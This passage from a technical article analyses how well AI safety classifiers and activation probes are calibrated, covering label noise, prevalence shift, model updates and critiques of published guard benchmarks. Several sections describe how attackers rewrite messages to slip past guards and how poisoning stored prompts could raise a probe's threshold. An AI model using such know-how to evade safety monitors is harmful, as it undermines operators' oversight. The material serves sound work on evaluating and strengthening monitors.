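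Resin measured these terms with isotonic regression too, and left the study of that method's possible biases to later work. Such biases could affect the small differences between the isotonic methods, but they could hardly explain the collapse under histogram binning, which is also visible in the accuracy.

### Why low thresholds need the most data

The bottom group of the example traffic has 9 harmful messages in 9,000, an observed rate of 0.1%. If those messages are a random sample from a larger stream, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.19%. This is precise enough for an operator with a cost ratio of 99, because the whole interval is far below the 1% threshold. At cost ratios from about 500 to 2,000, the threshold falls inside the interval, and 9,000 labels are too few to determine whether to flag this group, which is 90% of the traffic.

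The number of harmful messages, rather than the number of labels, limits precision. The middle group has only 900 messages, but 27 are harmful, and the interval for its harmful rate is about 2% to 4.3%, which is precise enough to show that B needs recalibrating. The estimated saving of 1,800 false alarms has an interval of about 900 to 3,000, so it is clearly above zero but known only roughly.

If an evaluator labels n messages from a group and finds none harmful, the upper 95% confidence limit on the group's harmful rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the threshold for a cost ratio of 9,999, the evaluator would have to label about 30,000 messages without finding a harmful one.

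Intervals for the terms themselves usually come from the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the labelled messages with replacement and recomputes the term for each. The bootstrap fails when a group contains no harmful messages, because no resample of that group will contain any either, and the interval for its rate runs from zero to zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes an alternative, consistency resampling, which redraws only the scores and generates new labels from an estimated calibration curve. This can produce harmful messages where the sample had none, provided that the curve is above zero there, as a smooth curve usually is and the isotonic curve is not.

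Both methods normally treat messages as independent. If one attacker sent 20 of the 27 harmful messages in the middle group, the data contain much less information than 27 independent messages would. Resampling whole accounts or conversations gives an interval that better accounts for this dependence.

### Wrong labels

Label errors matter most in the groups where harm is rarest. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless messages as harmful. In the bottom group, this adds about 9 mislabelled messages to the 9 that are truly harmful and doubles the observed rate to 0.2%. In the middle group, it adds about one to the 27 harmful messages. An operator with a cost ratio of 700 should pass the bottom group, at a cost of 6,300, but the faulty labels would lead it to flag the group, at a cost of 8,991.

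Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, write the observed rate as

observed rate = a + (b − a)r,

where a is the share of harmless messages that labellers mark as harmful and b is the share of harmful messages that they mark correctly. When r is close to zero, a dominates. Labelling more messages with the same labellers doesn't remove the error, and taking a majority vote among them need not remove it either. Recalibrating a classifier to match such labels can even make it worse calibrated to the truth.

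If a and b are known, the evaluator can compute r = (observed rate − a)/(b − a). With an observed rate of 0.2%, a = 0.1% and b = 1, this gives the correct 0.1%. But if the evaluator believes that a is 0.15%, the answer falls to 0.05%. The evaluator therefore needs to know a to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and measuring a that precisely is about as hard as measuring r itself.

Hanada and Futami show how to estimate both rates without true labels, from the pattern of agreement among three or more annotators, or between two annotators across high-scoring and low-scoring messages. The method assumes that annotators err independently and that their error rates don't depend on the guard's score. Both assumptions are doubtful for safety labels. Two language models used as annotators may misread the same borderline chemistry question, and the guard is also likely to give such questions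 middling scores.

A remedy for false positives that takes less work is to have an expert check every message labelled harmful in the low-scoring groups. The bottom group has only 18. Harmful messages that labellers overlooked are harder to find, because they are mixed in with almost 9,000 others, but they distort the rate less. If labellers miss a fifth of the harmful messages, the observed rate falls from 0.1% to 0.08%.

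### Choosing which messages to label

Most messages in a random sample are almost certainly harmless, so most of the labels go to them. An evaluator can instead label a larger fraction of the high-scoring messages and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose an operator has millions of messages in the same proportions as the example traffic and can label 10,000 of them. The table compares a random sample with one that includes a larger fraction of the upper groups, assuming that each group's observed rate matches its true rate.

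| Group | Labels, random | 95% interval | Labels, focused | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 9,000 | 0.05% to 0.19% | 5,000 | 0.03% to 0.23% |
| Middle | 900 | 2.0% to 4.3% | 4,000 | 2.5% to 3.6% |
| Top | 100 | 54% to 73% | 1,000 | 61% to 67% |

The focused sample halves the width of the middle group's interval and narrows the estimated saving from recalibrating B to between about 1,300 and 2,300 false alarms. It would be the wrong choice for an operator with a cost ratio near 1,000, who needs to know more about the bottom group. The labels should go to groups whose rates might be above or below a plausible threshold.

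The focused sample is 7.7% harmful, so the evaluator must weight each message by the inverse of its chance of selection to restore the true proportions. A labelled message from the bottom group counts 1.8 times as much as one in the random sample, one from the middle group 0.225 times and one from the top group 0.1 times. Young's weighted version of the Murphy decomposition works with these sampling weights. Merkle and Hartman (2018) extended it in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* to a geopolitical tournament with daily forecasts, where questions open for months would otherwise have counted for more than short ones. CORP can also use sampling weights because isotonic regression accepts a weight for each case, as in the insurance examples of *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*.

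Large weights make the estimates sensitive to individual labels. If the evaluator labels only one in 100 of the bottom group's messages and one turns out to be harmful, that message counts as 100 harmful messages, as many as the example traffic contains in total. A bootstrap should therefore resample each group separately and keep the weights.

Weighting cannot correct for messages that had no chance of being selected for labeling. Many operators label only what the guard flags, because reviewers look at those messages anyway. With A and a cost ratio of 99, those labels would cover the top two groups and include all 909 false alarms but none of the 9 misses. The operator also needs to label at least a small random sample of the messages the guard lets through.

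## When test data differ from real traffic

Sampling weights can correct an uneven sample of an operator's own traffic, but many tests of safety classifiers use public benchmarks, whose messages come from elsewhere and are harmful far more often. The seven benchmarks that Hu combined supply about 200 items each, roughly half of them harmful. In real traffic, the harmful share can be a thousand times smaller. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

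### Correcting for prevalence

Suppose that only the prevalence changes, from π to π′. Harmful messages look the same as before, and so do harmless ones. Let h be the share of harmful messages that receive a particular score, and b the share of harmless messages that receive it. Among messages with that score, the odds of harm are

r/(1 − r) = [π/(1 − π)] × (h/b).

Since h and b don't depend on the prevalence,

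new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

The prevalence odds are 1 on a balanced test set and 1/99 in traffic where 1% of messages are harmful. A calibrated score of 0.5 on the balanced set therefore corresponds to odds of 1/99 in that traffic, or a probability of 0.01. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, or only 0.047 if 0.05% of messages are harmful.

Correcting scores from a balanced test set to a 1% base rate exactly undoes class weights of 99 to 1, so it turns classifier D's inflated scores back into classifier A's.

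*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) derives the correction for any number of classes. This correction is popular with lenders, who use it to adapt estimated default risks to a new set of borrowers, according to Tasche (2025) in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*.

### What changes and what stays the same

The table applies A's scores of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.64, without correction, to traffic with four different prevalences.

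| Prevalence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00109 | 0.000096 | 0.000999 | 0.00199 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.00408 | 0.0099 | 0.00582 |
| 10% | 0.0119 | 0.0578 | 0.09 | 0.0441 |
| 50% | 0.138 | 0.174 | 0.25 | 0.214 |

In every row, the AUC is 0.937, and an operator who flags scores of 0.01 or more misses 9% of harmful messages and flags 9.2% of harmless ones. These measures don't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless messages, but all three terms of the Murphy decomposition do. A description of A as "well calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it names the population.

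At a prevalence of 0.1%, A's Brier score is twice that of a constant score equal to the prevalence. The odds correction removes all of the miscalibration and lowers the Brier score to 0.00090. With a cost ratio of 99, an operator who trusts the uncorrected scores still flags the middle group, although only 0.3% of it is now harmful. The total cost is equivalent to about 1,006 false alarms per 10,000 messages, which is worse than passing everything (990). With corrected scores, the operator flags only the top group, and the total cost falls to 393.

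Prevalence can also reverse the choice between two models. In Hu's tests, OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%. If each error has a cost of 1, Qwen has a much lower average cost per message on balanced data (0.14 against 0.32). At 1% prevalence, OLMo has the lower cost (0.10 against 0.19), although passing every message would reduce it to 0.01. If the cost of missing a harmful message rises to 99 at the same prevalence, Qwen again has the lower cost (0.27 against 0.63).

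### Estimating the new prevalence

The correction requires the new prevalence, which an operator may not know. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled messages. Their method corrects every score using the current guess, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. If A's operator starts from 1% and the true prevalence is 0.1%, the first three steps give 0.63%, 0.45% and 0.35%. In a test on artificial data, a neural network trained on balanced classes was applied to data in which 10% of cases were positive. The method estimated the prevalence at 14.7%, and using that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true prevalence would have given 94.0%.

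An older method calculates prevalence from the share of messages flagged and the known miss and false-alarm rates. Its estimate in the same test was worse, at 18.1%, and when harm is rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate can greatly distort the result. If A's false-alarm rate rises from 9.18% to 9.28% without the operator noticing, the method gives a prevalence of 0.22% when the true value is 0.1%.

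Both methods rely on what the operator learned from older labelled data. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best way to recalibrate after a change in prevalence is to apply the best recalibration for the old data and then the shift correction, so old labels remain useful.

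### Averaging over a range of prevalences

When the prevalence is uncertain, an evaluator can average over a range of values. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues fix the cost ratio and set lower and upper limits on prevalence. At each prevalence in that range, they apply the odds correction to the scores, make decisions at the cost threshold and calculate the net benefit. They average the results uniformly over the log-odds of prevalence, because the prevalence of a disease can differ between populations by orders of magnitude. As with their log-odds interval score, the result is a logarithmic penalty on clipped scores.

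Clipping the prevalence range determines which calibration errors affect the result. With a cost ratio of 99 and prevalences from 0.1% to 10%, correcting A's scores and keeping the threshold at 0.01 leads to the same decisions as keeping A's original scores and moving the threshold from 0.0925 at the lowest prevalence to 0.0009 at the highest. An error affects the result only if some threshold in this range falls between the wrong score and the correct one. B gives a score of 0.005 instead of 0.03, which leads to wrong decisions at prevalences from 0.33% to 2.0%, or 39% of the range in log-odds. C gives 0.95 instead of 0.64, which changes no decisions because both scores are above every threshold in the range.

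Flores and colleagues applied the approach to predictions of death in intensive care. The model separated survivors from non-survivors better among African American patients than among Caucasian patients, but it was badly miscalibrated for African American patients and barely miscalibrated for Caucasian patients. Both effects are in the same units, so an evaluator can compare their sizes. The public data set has too few African American patients to support a general conclusion about the model.

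One can average over cost ratios as well as prevalences, but the formulas become hard to interpret. A more serious limitation for safety work is the assumption that the content within each class is the same in test data and real traffic. This is plausible for a disease that produces the same symptoms wherever it occurs, but much less so for messages, because people choose their words.

### Changes in content

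The odds correction is wrong when prevalence rises only because more messages fall into a high-scoring group. Suppose a news event doubles the top group in the example traffic from 100 messages to 200, and 64% of them are still harmful. Prevalence rises to 1.6%, but A's scores are still right. Applying the correction would raise the middle group's score from 0.03 to 0.048 and make A miscalibrated.

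An operator can tell the two cases apart without labels, because a pure change in prevalence changes the group sizes in fixed proportion to one another. If it had caused the top group to grow from 1% to 2% of traffic, the middle group would have grown from 9.0% to 9.3%. After the news event, the middle group instead shrinks to 8.9%. An operator with new labels can also check the AUC. Tasche notes that a pure change in prevalence does not affect the AUC, so a real change in AUC means that something else has changed too. An unchanged AUC does not show that only prevalence has changed, since other shifts can also preserve it.

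The harmful share r can change even if the risk of each kind of message stays the same. A score group usually mixes several kinds, and r is the average of their risks, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose again that half of A's middle group is in English, with a harmful share of 0.7%, and the other half has a share of 5.3%. If English falls to a tenth of the group, r rises from 3% to 4.9%. A still outputs 0.03, so miscalibration rises from zero to 0.00003. Resolution also rises, from 0.00408 to 0.00417, because r appears in both terms. No single correction based on the overall prevalence can fix this, because the other groups are unaffected.

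*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and uses unlabelled data to estimate how the mixture has changed. This method would suit the language example, but not a new kind of attack that belongs to none of the old subclasses.

An operator who knows the new prevalence but not why it changed can take a more cautious approach and add the same amount to every score, so that the average score equals the prevalence. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) shows that this always lowers the Brier score, whatever kind of shift has occurred, provided that the average was wrong and the prevalence is known exactly. The gain can be modest. D's average score on the example traffic is 0.159, and subtracting 0.149 from every score removes 40% of its miscalibration, whereas the odds correction removes all of it. The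 subtraction also gives the bottom group a score of −0.06, but the paper includes a bounded version that keeps scores between 0 and 1.

### Users who adapt

Attackers can change how often messages with a given score are harmful by rewriting their messages until they pass. Suppose they disguise half of the 64 harmful messages in A's top group so that they score 0.001. The bottom group then has 41 harmful messages among 9,032, and the top group has 32 among 68. The prevalence is still 1%, so the odds correction leaves the scores unchanged.

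Under the Brier score, miscalibration rises from zero to 0.00021 and resolution falls from 0.00408 to 0.00151. For an operator with a cost ratio of 99, the total cost rises from 1,800 to 4,968. The whole increase comes from lost resolution, and recalibration wouldn't help because the bottom group's harmful share is 0.45%, still below the cost threshold. The operator would hardly see the attack in the distribution of scores, since only 32 messages in 10,000 have moved. To find it, the operator needs labels on messages that the guard let through.

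Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe similar difficulties at Google DeepMind. Their probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text dilutes a short harmful passage. Designs that pick out the highest-scoring parts of the text handled length better, but the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the probe. The team deliberately drew its test data from different distributions than its training and validation data. This gives a better estimate of how a threshold will perform in use than randomly splitting one data set would, but it can't show how the threshold will perform against new attacks.

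### When the underlying model changes

A probe's scores can also shift when the messages stay the same, because an update to the language model changes the activations that the probe reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this in 18 comparisons covering 16 updates of public models. For each comparison, they trained a probe on the old version and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same prompts through the new version and applied the same probe and threshold.

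The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 comparisons, fell by at least half in one, and changed less in seven. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. The largest rise in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12%, was between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Mistral model, and detection of harmful prompts rose from 40% to 79%. In the one comparison where the false-alarm rate fell by at least half, between two later Mistral versions, detection fell from 74% to 37%.

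The cost ratio determines whether such a shift is damaging. With the example traffic's prevalence and a ratio of 99, the first update would cut the total cost from about 6,100 to 3,600, because a 1% false-alarm target was too strict for that operator. The second update would raise the total cost from about 2,700 to 6,300. At a ratio of 10, the first update would more than double the cost.

An AUC check can miss these changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tests whether probes go stale, mainly by looking for large falls in AUC, and none of the 18 probes met its criteria for staleness. Across all the model layers that Shire and Kim examined in their first set of updates, a rule based on those criteria caught 2% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. Estimating the new rate from stored harmless prompts caught 92% of those cases and correctly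 ruled out a change of that size in 90% of the others.

The updates mostly shifted and stretched the scores without reordering them much. This resembles a relabelling of the scores, which changes miscalibration but not resolution, although Shire and Kim measured error rates at a threshold, not the calibration of probabilities. They also tested several repairs that need no new labels, using nine of the comparisons.

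| Repair | False-alarm rate afterwards, as a multiple of the target |
|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Reset the threshold on fresh harmless prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Match the old threshold's rank in unlabelled traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| The same, but 5% of the new traffic is harmful | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Rescale the probe's inputs using traffic that is 1% harmful | 4.7 to 24.4 |

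Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts works because the false-alarm rate depends only on those prompts. Matching ranks in live traffic instead makes the threshold depend on prevalence. When harmful prompts became more common, they took up more of the places above the threshold and pushed it up, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%. Using stored harmless prompts has a different weakness, because an attacker who replaced 10 of the 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts could raise the threshold so far that the probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

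Resetting a probe's threshold restores the false-alarm rate at that threshold, but it doesn't restore the detection rate or the calibration of the probabilities. After the first Mistral update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. An operator who needs calibrated probabilities should label some harmful messages again.

The study covers models of up to 9 billion parameters and probes that Shire and Kim trained, so the frequencies may not apply to commercial systems. Eight of the 11 large shifts came from the first nine comparisons, which mostly involved turning base models into assistants. The other nine comparisons involved updates to models that were mostly assistants already, but they also used a different input format, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

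### What a tester should record

An operator can apply a tester's decomposition to its own traffic only if the tester records the prevalence of the test set, and ideally the number of harmful and harmless messages in each score group. With those counts, the operator can recompute all three terms for any prevalence, as in the table for A, as long as its traffic is similar in content to the test set.

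To judge whether the test data resemble real traffic, the operator needs to know where the messages came from and how the tester chose them. OpenAI, for example, selects test conversations that are likely to make its models fail, and warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. The record should also give the dates the messages were sent, because attackers adapt and OpenAI expects its prevalence estimates to change with its users' behaviour.

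The tester should record the exact version of the classifier, the exact version of the model whose activations it reads if it is a probe, and the input format. In three of Shire and Kim's comparisons, the update changed the text around the user's prompt, and the false-alarm rate more than doubled in two of those three.

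## What published tests of safety classifiers show

No published test of a safety classifier appears to split a Brier score into Murphy's three terms or to weight a proper score by cost. Researchers usually report the ECE and error rates at a threshold of 0.5, and sometimes a Brier score or an AUC. Readers can use these figures to calculate some costs, and occasionally to put limits on the missing Murphy terms.

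### Error rates and their cost

Hu's balanced benchmark, Safety-Flag, contains about 1,400 items in seven datasets, including toxic remarks, disguised attacks, immoral acts and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Hu tested six general-purpose models and four dedicated guard models on it, plus three more models for reference.

The table gives the error rates of the general-purpose and reference models. The last two columns convert them into a cost per message, counted in false alarms, for traffic that is 1% harmful:

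cost = 0.99 × false-alarm rate + 0.01 × cost ratio × miss rate.

This assumes that each model makes errors at the same rates on real traffic as on the benchmark.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Cost at ratio 10 | Cost at ratio 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.193 | 0.270 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | not available | 0.115 | 0.288 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 0.146 | 0.081 | 0.303 |
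| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.277 | 0.344 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.5% | 20.8% | 0.109 | 0.184 | 0.369 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.176 | 0.408 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.409 | 0.500 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.151 | 0.633 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.847 | 0.916 |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 100% | | 0.100 | 0.990 |

At a cost ratio of 10, only gpt-4.1-mini has a lower cost than having no classifier. At a ratio of 99, every model does, although Llama-3.1-8B does so only barely.

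Hu concludes that OLMo is the preferred model when at most 5% of content is harmful, unless misses are much worse than false alarms. This comparison omits the option of flagging nothing. Let u be the cost ratio times the number of harmful messages per harmless one. The loss per harmless message is u for flagging nothing, 0.098 + 0.541u for OLMo, and 0.186 + 0.087u for Qwen2.5-32B. OLMo has a lower loss than Qwen only when u is below 0.194, and a lower loss than flagging nothing only when u is above 0.214. OLMo therefore never has the lowest loss of the three, whatever the prevalence or cost ratio, though the margin is narrow enough that a different sample of items could change this.

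Hu tested the four guards on six of the datasets, leaving out one about everyday morality. At a ratio of 99, WildGuard has the lowest cost, 0.238, compared with 0.285 for Qwen2.5-32B on the same six, but some of WildGuard's training data overlap with one of these datasets. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma rarely raise false alarms, so their cost is lower than that of flagging nothing even at a ratio of 10 (0.082 and 0.088). ShieldGemma misses half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. An operator with the same narrow policy would not count all of those items as misses.

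### What one temperature changes

All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu corrected this by dividing each model's logit difference by a single temperature, fitted on half the items and tested on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This rescaling changes only miscalibration because it maps the scores one-to-one.

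Temperature scaling doesn't change decisions at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing a logit by a positive number never changes its sign. Hu adds that it doesn't change any decisions, but at other thresholds it can change almost all of them. With a temperature of 9, a score of 0.001 becomes 0.32. An operator flagging at 0.1 would now flag that message, and would pass only messages whose original score was below about three in a billion.

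The operator therefore has to choose the threshold again after scaling and allow for prevalence, since Hu fitted the temperatures to balanced data. For traffic that is 1% harmful, the odds correction lowers the score of 0.32 to 0.005, so an operator with a cost ratio of 99 should pass the message after all. For that operator, 0.5 on the balanced scale is the right threshold if the scaled scores are calibrated. At a ratio of 10 the right threshold is 0.91, so the models could do better than the table suggests. With a temperature of 9, a score reaches 0.91 only if the logit for "harmful" exceeds the logit for "harmless" by more than 20. Most software would round the original probability to 1 long before that, so an engineer needs the logits.

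Temperature scaling also can't correct a bias towards one answer. Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 0.118 after scaling, the highest of the six. Only 52% of the items it flags are harmful, and scaling can bring their scores closer to 0.5 but never below it. Adding a constant to the logit as well could move them below 0.5.

Whether a model leans toward flagging can depend on details of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's false alarm rate on the morality dataset rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. An engineer who changes the prompt should therefore recalibrate the classifier.

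How well a fitted temperature works also depends on the source of the data used to fit it. A single temperature lowered the ECE of ResponseGuard, Na's guard, from 4.3% to 1.5%. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve datasets. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a small set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, and applied it to the other datasets. On the four other prompt datasets that contain both harmful and harmless items, the average ECE fell slightly for four of the six guards that classify prompts and rose for two, never by more than 1.5 percentage points. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better.

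### What the ECE leaves out

Hu and Liu and colleagues bin predictions by confidence, so a message scored 0.03 and one scored 0.97 fall into the same bin, and their errors can cancel.

Suppose a guard scores 100 messages at 0.05, of which 10 are harmful, and another 100 at 0.95, all of them harmful. Its confidence in its predicted label is 95% for every message, and 190 of the 200 labels are correct, so the ECE is zero. But the harmful share of the first group is 10%, twice the guard's score. An operator with a cost ratio of 12 has a threshold of 0.077 and would pass that group at a cost of 120, although flagging it would cost only 90.

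Hu also calculates the ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. The separate values help show which errors a model makes confidently, but they are a poor measure of calibration. Among harmful items, accuracy is the share that the model flags, so a model that is nearly always certain has an ECE close to its miss rate. Gemma's ECE on these items is 0.073, and its miss rate is 0.075. Among harmless items, the six models have the same order by ECE as by false-alarm rate.

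A perfectly calibrated classifier can have a high ECE when the ECE is computed only on harmful messages. Classifier A gives every group in the example traffic its true rate of harmful messages, yet its ECE on the harmful messages alone is 0.58. Checking whether 3% of the messages scored 0.03 are harmful requires counting the harmless ones too.

The same problem arises when every message in a test set is harmful. Every group then has a harmful share of 1, so uncertainty and resolution are both zero and the entire Brier score is miscalibration. A classifier that always outputs 1 gets the best possible score. On the harmful messages in the example traffic, A has a Brier score of 0.43, while D, which inflates every score, gets 0.09.

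Two of the seven prompt datasets that Liu and colleagues use, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain only harmful items, and leaving them out changes the results considerably. The table gives each guard's average ECE, in percent, before and after contextual calibration. This correction divides the guard's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" by those it gives for a blank message, so it needs no labelled data.

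| Guard | Before, all seven | Before, five mixed | After, all seven | After, five mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 19.7 | 25.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 20.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 | 21.7 | 15.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 | 21.8 | 15.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 33.7 |

WildGuard is the best-calibrated guard across all seven datasets, but Aegis-Guard-Permissive is best on the five mixed ones. Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for classifying prompts because it improves five of the six guards, but it improves only two on the mixed datasets.

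WildGuard gives a blank message a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm it assigns to every message by about 199. On the HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, the correction lowers WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.3% to 0.1%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where more than two thirds of the items are harmless, it raises the ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%. Class weights of 199 to 1 would inflate calibrated scores in the same way.

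Liu and colleagues' main finding holds despite this objection. Every guard had an average ECE above 15% on the mixed prompt datasets, and most of the guards made the majority of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

### Calibration under attack

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on about 600 HarmBench cases in which attackers had rewritten requests to get past safety measures. The ECE for classifying these prompts ranged from 35% for WildGuard to 69% for Llama-Guard. WildGuard's ECE on the original HarmBench prompts was 6%. The same six guards were better calibrated when they classified the responses, with ECEs from 12% to 31%. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks change prompts more than they change responses.

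Temperature scaling hardly helped with the attack prompts, lowering WildGuard's ECE from 34.9% to 34.3%. The temperature was fitted to ordinary prompts, so recalibrating on attack prompts might help more. The classifier's remaining resolution limits what recalibration could achieve, and ECE does not measure resolution.

Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10% on responses from Llama 2 and 49% on responses from Solar. These subsets contain only 69 and 45 responses, and small samples inflate the ECE, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

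Some guards make errors because they judge a response partly by its prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* tests this by pairing each of 250 safe responses with both a safe and an unsafe prompt. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard called 42 percentage points more of the responses unsafe, and all of these extra flags are false alarms. Such a guard can still be calibrated on average, because responses to harmful requests are harmful more often. But it gives a polite refusal too high a score. Relabelling the scores cannot fix this error, which is a form of grouping loss.

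### When a Brier score stands in for calibration

*Safety Reconstructed* introduces LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the logit of the score, whereas other guards predict the label directly from the text. By Bayes' rule, LLaDA-Guard's score is the right probability only if half of all messages are harmful, so an operator would have to apply the odds correction before using it on real traffic.

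Averaged over seven datasets, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE of 13 guards (0.088) and the lowest Brier score (0.085). One of the datasets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", so a guard that labels every prompt safe with complete certainty gets a perfect score on it. Without PHTest, LLaDA-Guard still has the lowest ECE, at 0.077, but WildGuard is close behind at 0.088, and Llama Guard 3 drops from second place to fifth.

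The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, although it also depends on resolution. The largest Qwen3Guard model has a worse Brier score (0.113) than LLaDA-Guard but ranks messages slightly better. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the share of flags that are correct as the threshold changes, is 94.1%, against 92.7% for LLaDA-Guard. Much of the gap in Brier scores is therefore probably due to miscalibration, and recalibrating Qwen3Guard might close it.

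The paper also compares LLaDA-Guard with a version that uses the same weights but predicts the label directly. The reconstruction method raises the average F1 across five datasets from 0.79 to 0.86. The paper reports no such comparison for calibration, so it is unclear how much of the low ECE comes from the scoring method and how much from the underlying model.

### A Brier score without outcomes

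In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a guard that uses the first few tokens of a language model's response to estimate how likely the finished response is to be harmful. They had the model complete each opening 16 times and used a judge model to label the completions. The share labelled harmful is the guard's target in both training and testing. They use "Brier score" to mean the mean squared difference between the guard's estimate and this share.

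An ordinary Brier score would compare the estimate with the outcome of one completion. Let q be the true chance that a completion is harmful, as the judge defines it, and p the guard's estimate. The expected scores are

ordinary: (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

against 16 samples: (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/16.

The sampled version removes fifteen sixteenths of the irreducible loss, which comes from randomness that no guard could predict, so it measures the guard's own errors more precisely. An evaluator can also estimate the true risk of a single case by running it again, which is rarely possible. But the sampled version's scores are far lower than ordinary Brier scores, so they are not comparable with LLaDA-Guard's.

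The published figures allow a rough conversion to ordinary Brier scores. For responses by Qwen3-8B to prompts from the PKU dataset, the harmful share in 16 samples typically differed by 0.071 from the share in 128, which implies an average q(1 − q) of about 0.07 to 0.09. ProbGuard's score of 0.014 then corresponds to an ordinary Brier score of about 0.08 to 0.10, and the best competitor's 0.115 to about 0.18 to 0.20. The ranking and the absolute gap stay the same, but ProbGuard's relative improvement falls from 88% to about 50–55%.

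ProbGuard had the best sampled Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the best ECE in eight. Huang and colleagues bin by estimated risk instead of by confidence in a verdict, so their ECE avoids the cancellation described above. The comparison favours ProbGuard, though, because it was trained on targets of this kind, while many of the other classifiers were designed for finished text but were given only ten tokens.

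The guard is also calibrated to the judge's labels, which can differ from actual harm. On the PKU data, the judge labelled 5.8% of harmless responses as harmful. If those errors are spread evenly, an opening that never leads to harm would still have an average target of about 0.058. An operator with a cost ratio of 99 who trusted scores calibrated to these targets would therefore flag everything.

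In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard cut the success rate of each of six attacks to 1% or less. The results do not include the false-alarm rate at the threshold used, and a guard that stopped every response would also have cut the rates to zero.

### Limits on the missing terms

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) reports the Brier score, AUC and prevalence together, which is enough to bound the Murphy terms. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had an AUC of 0.968 on a dataset of prompt-injection attempts, but its Brier score was 0.464. Half of the items are harmful, so always predicting the base rate of 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25.

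Subtracting the uncertainty term shows that miscalibration exceeds resolution by 0.214. The AUC then gives a minimum for resolution:

1. If no cut-off has a Youden index (harmful share flagged minus harmless share flagged) above J, the AUC can be at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. An AUC of 0.968 therefore requires a cut-off with an index of at least 0.747.
2. Using only that cut-off merges the scores into two groups, which cannot raise resolution. On balanced data, two such groups have a resolution of at least J²/4, or 0.14.

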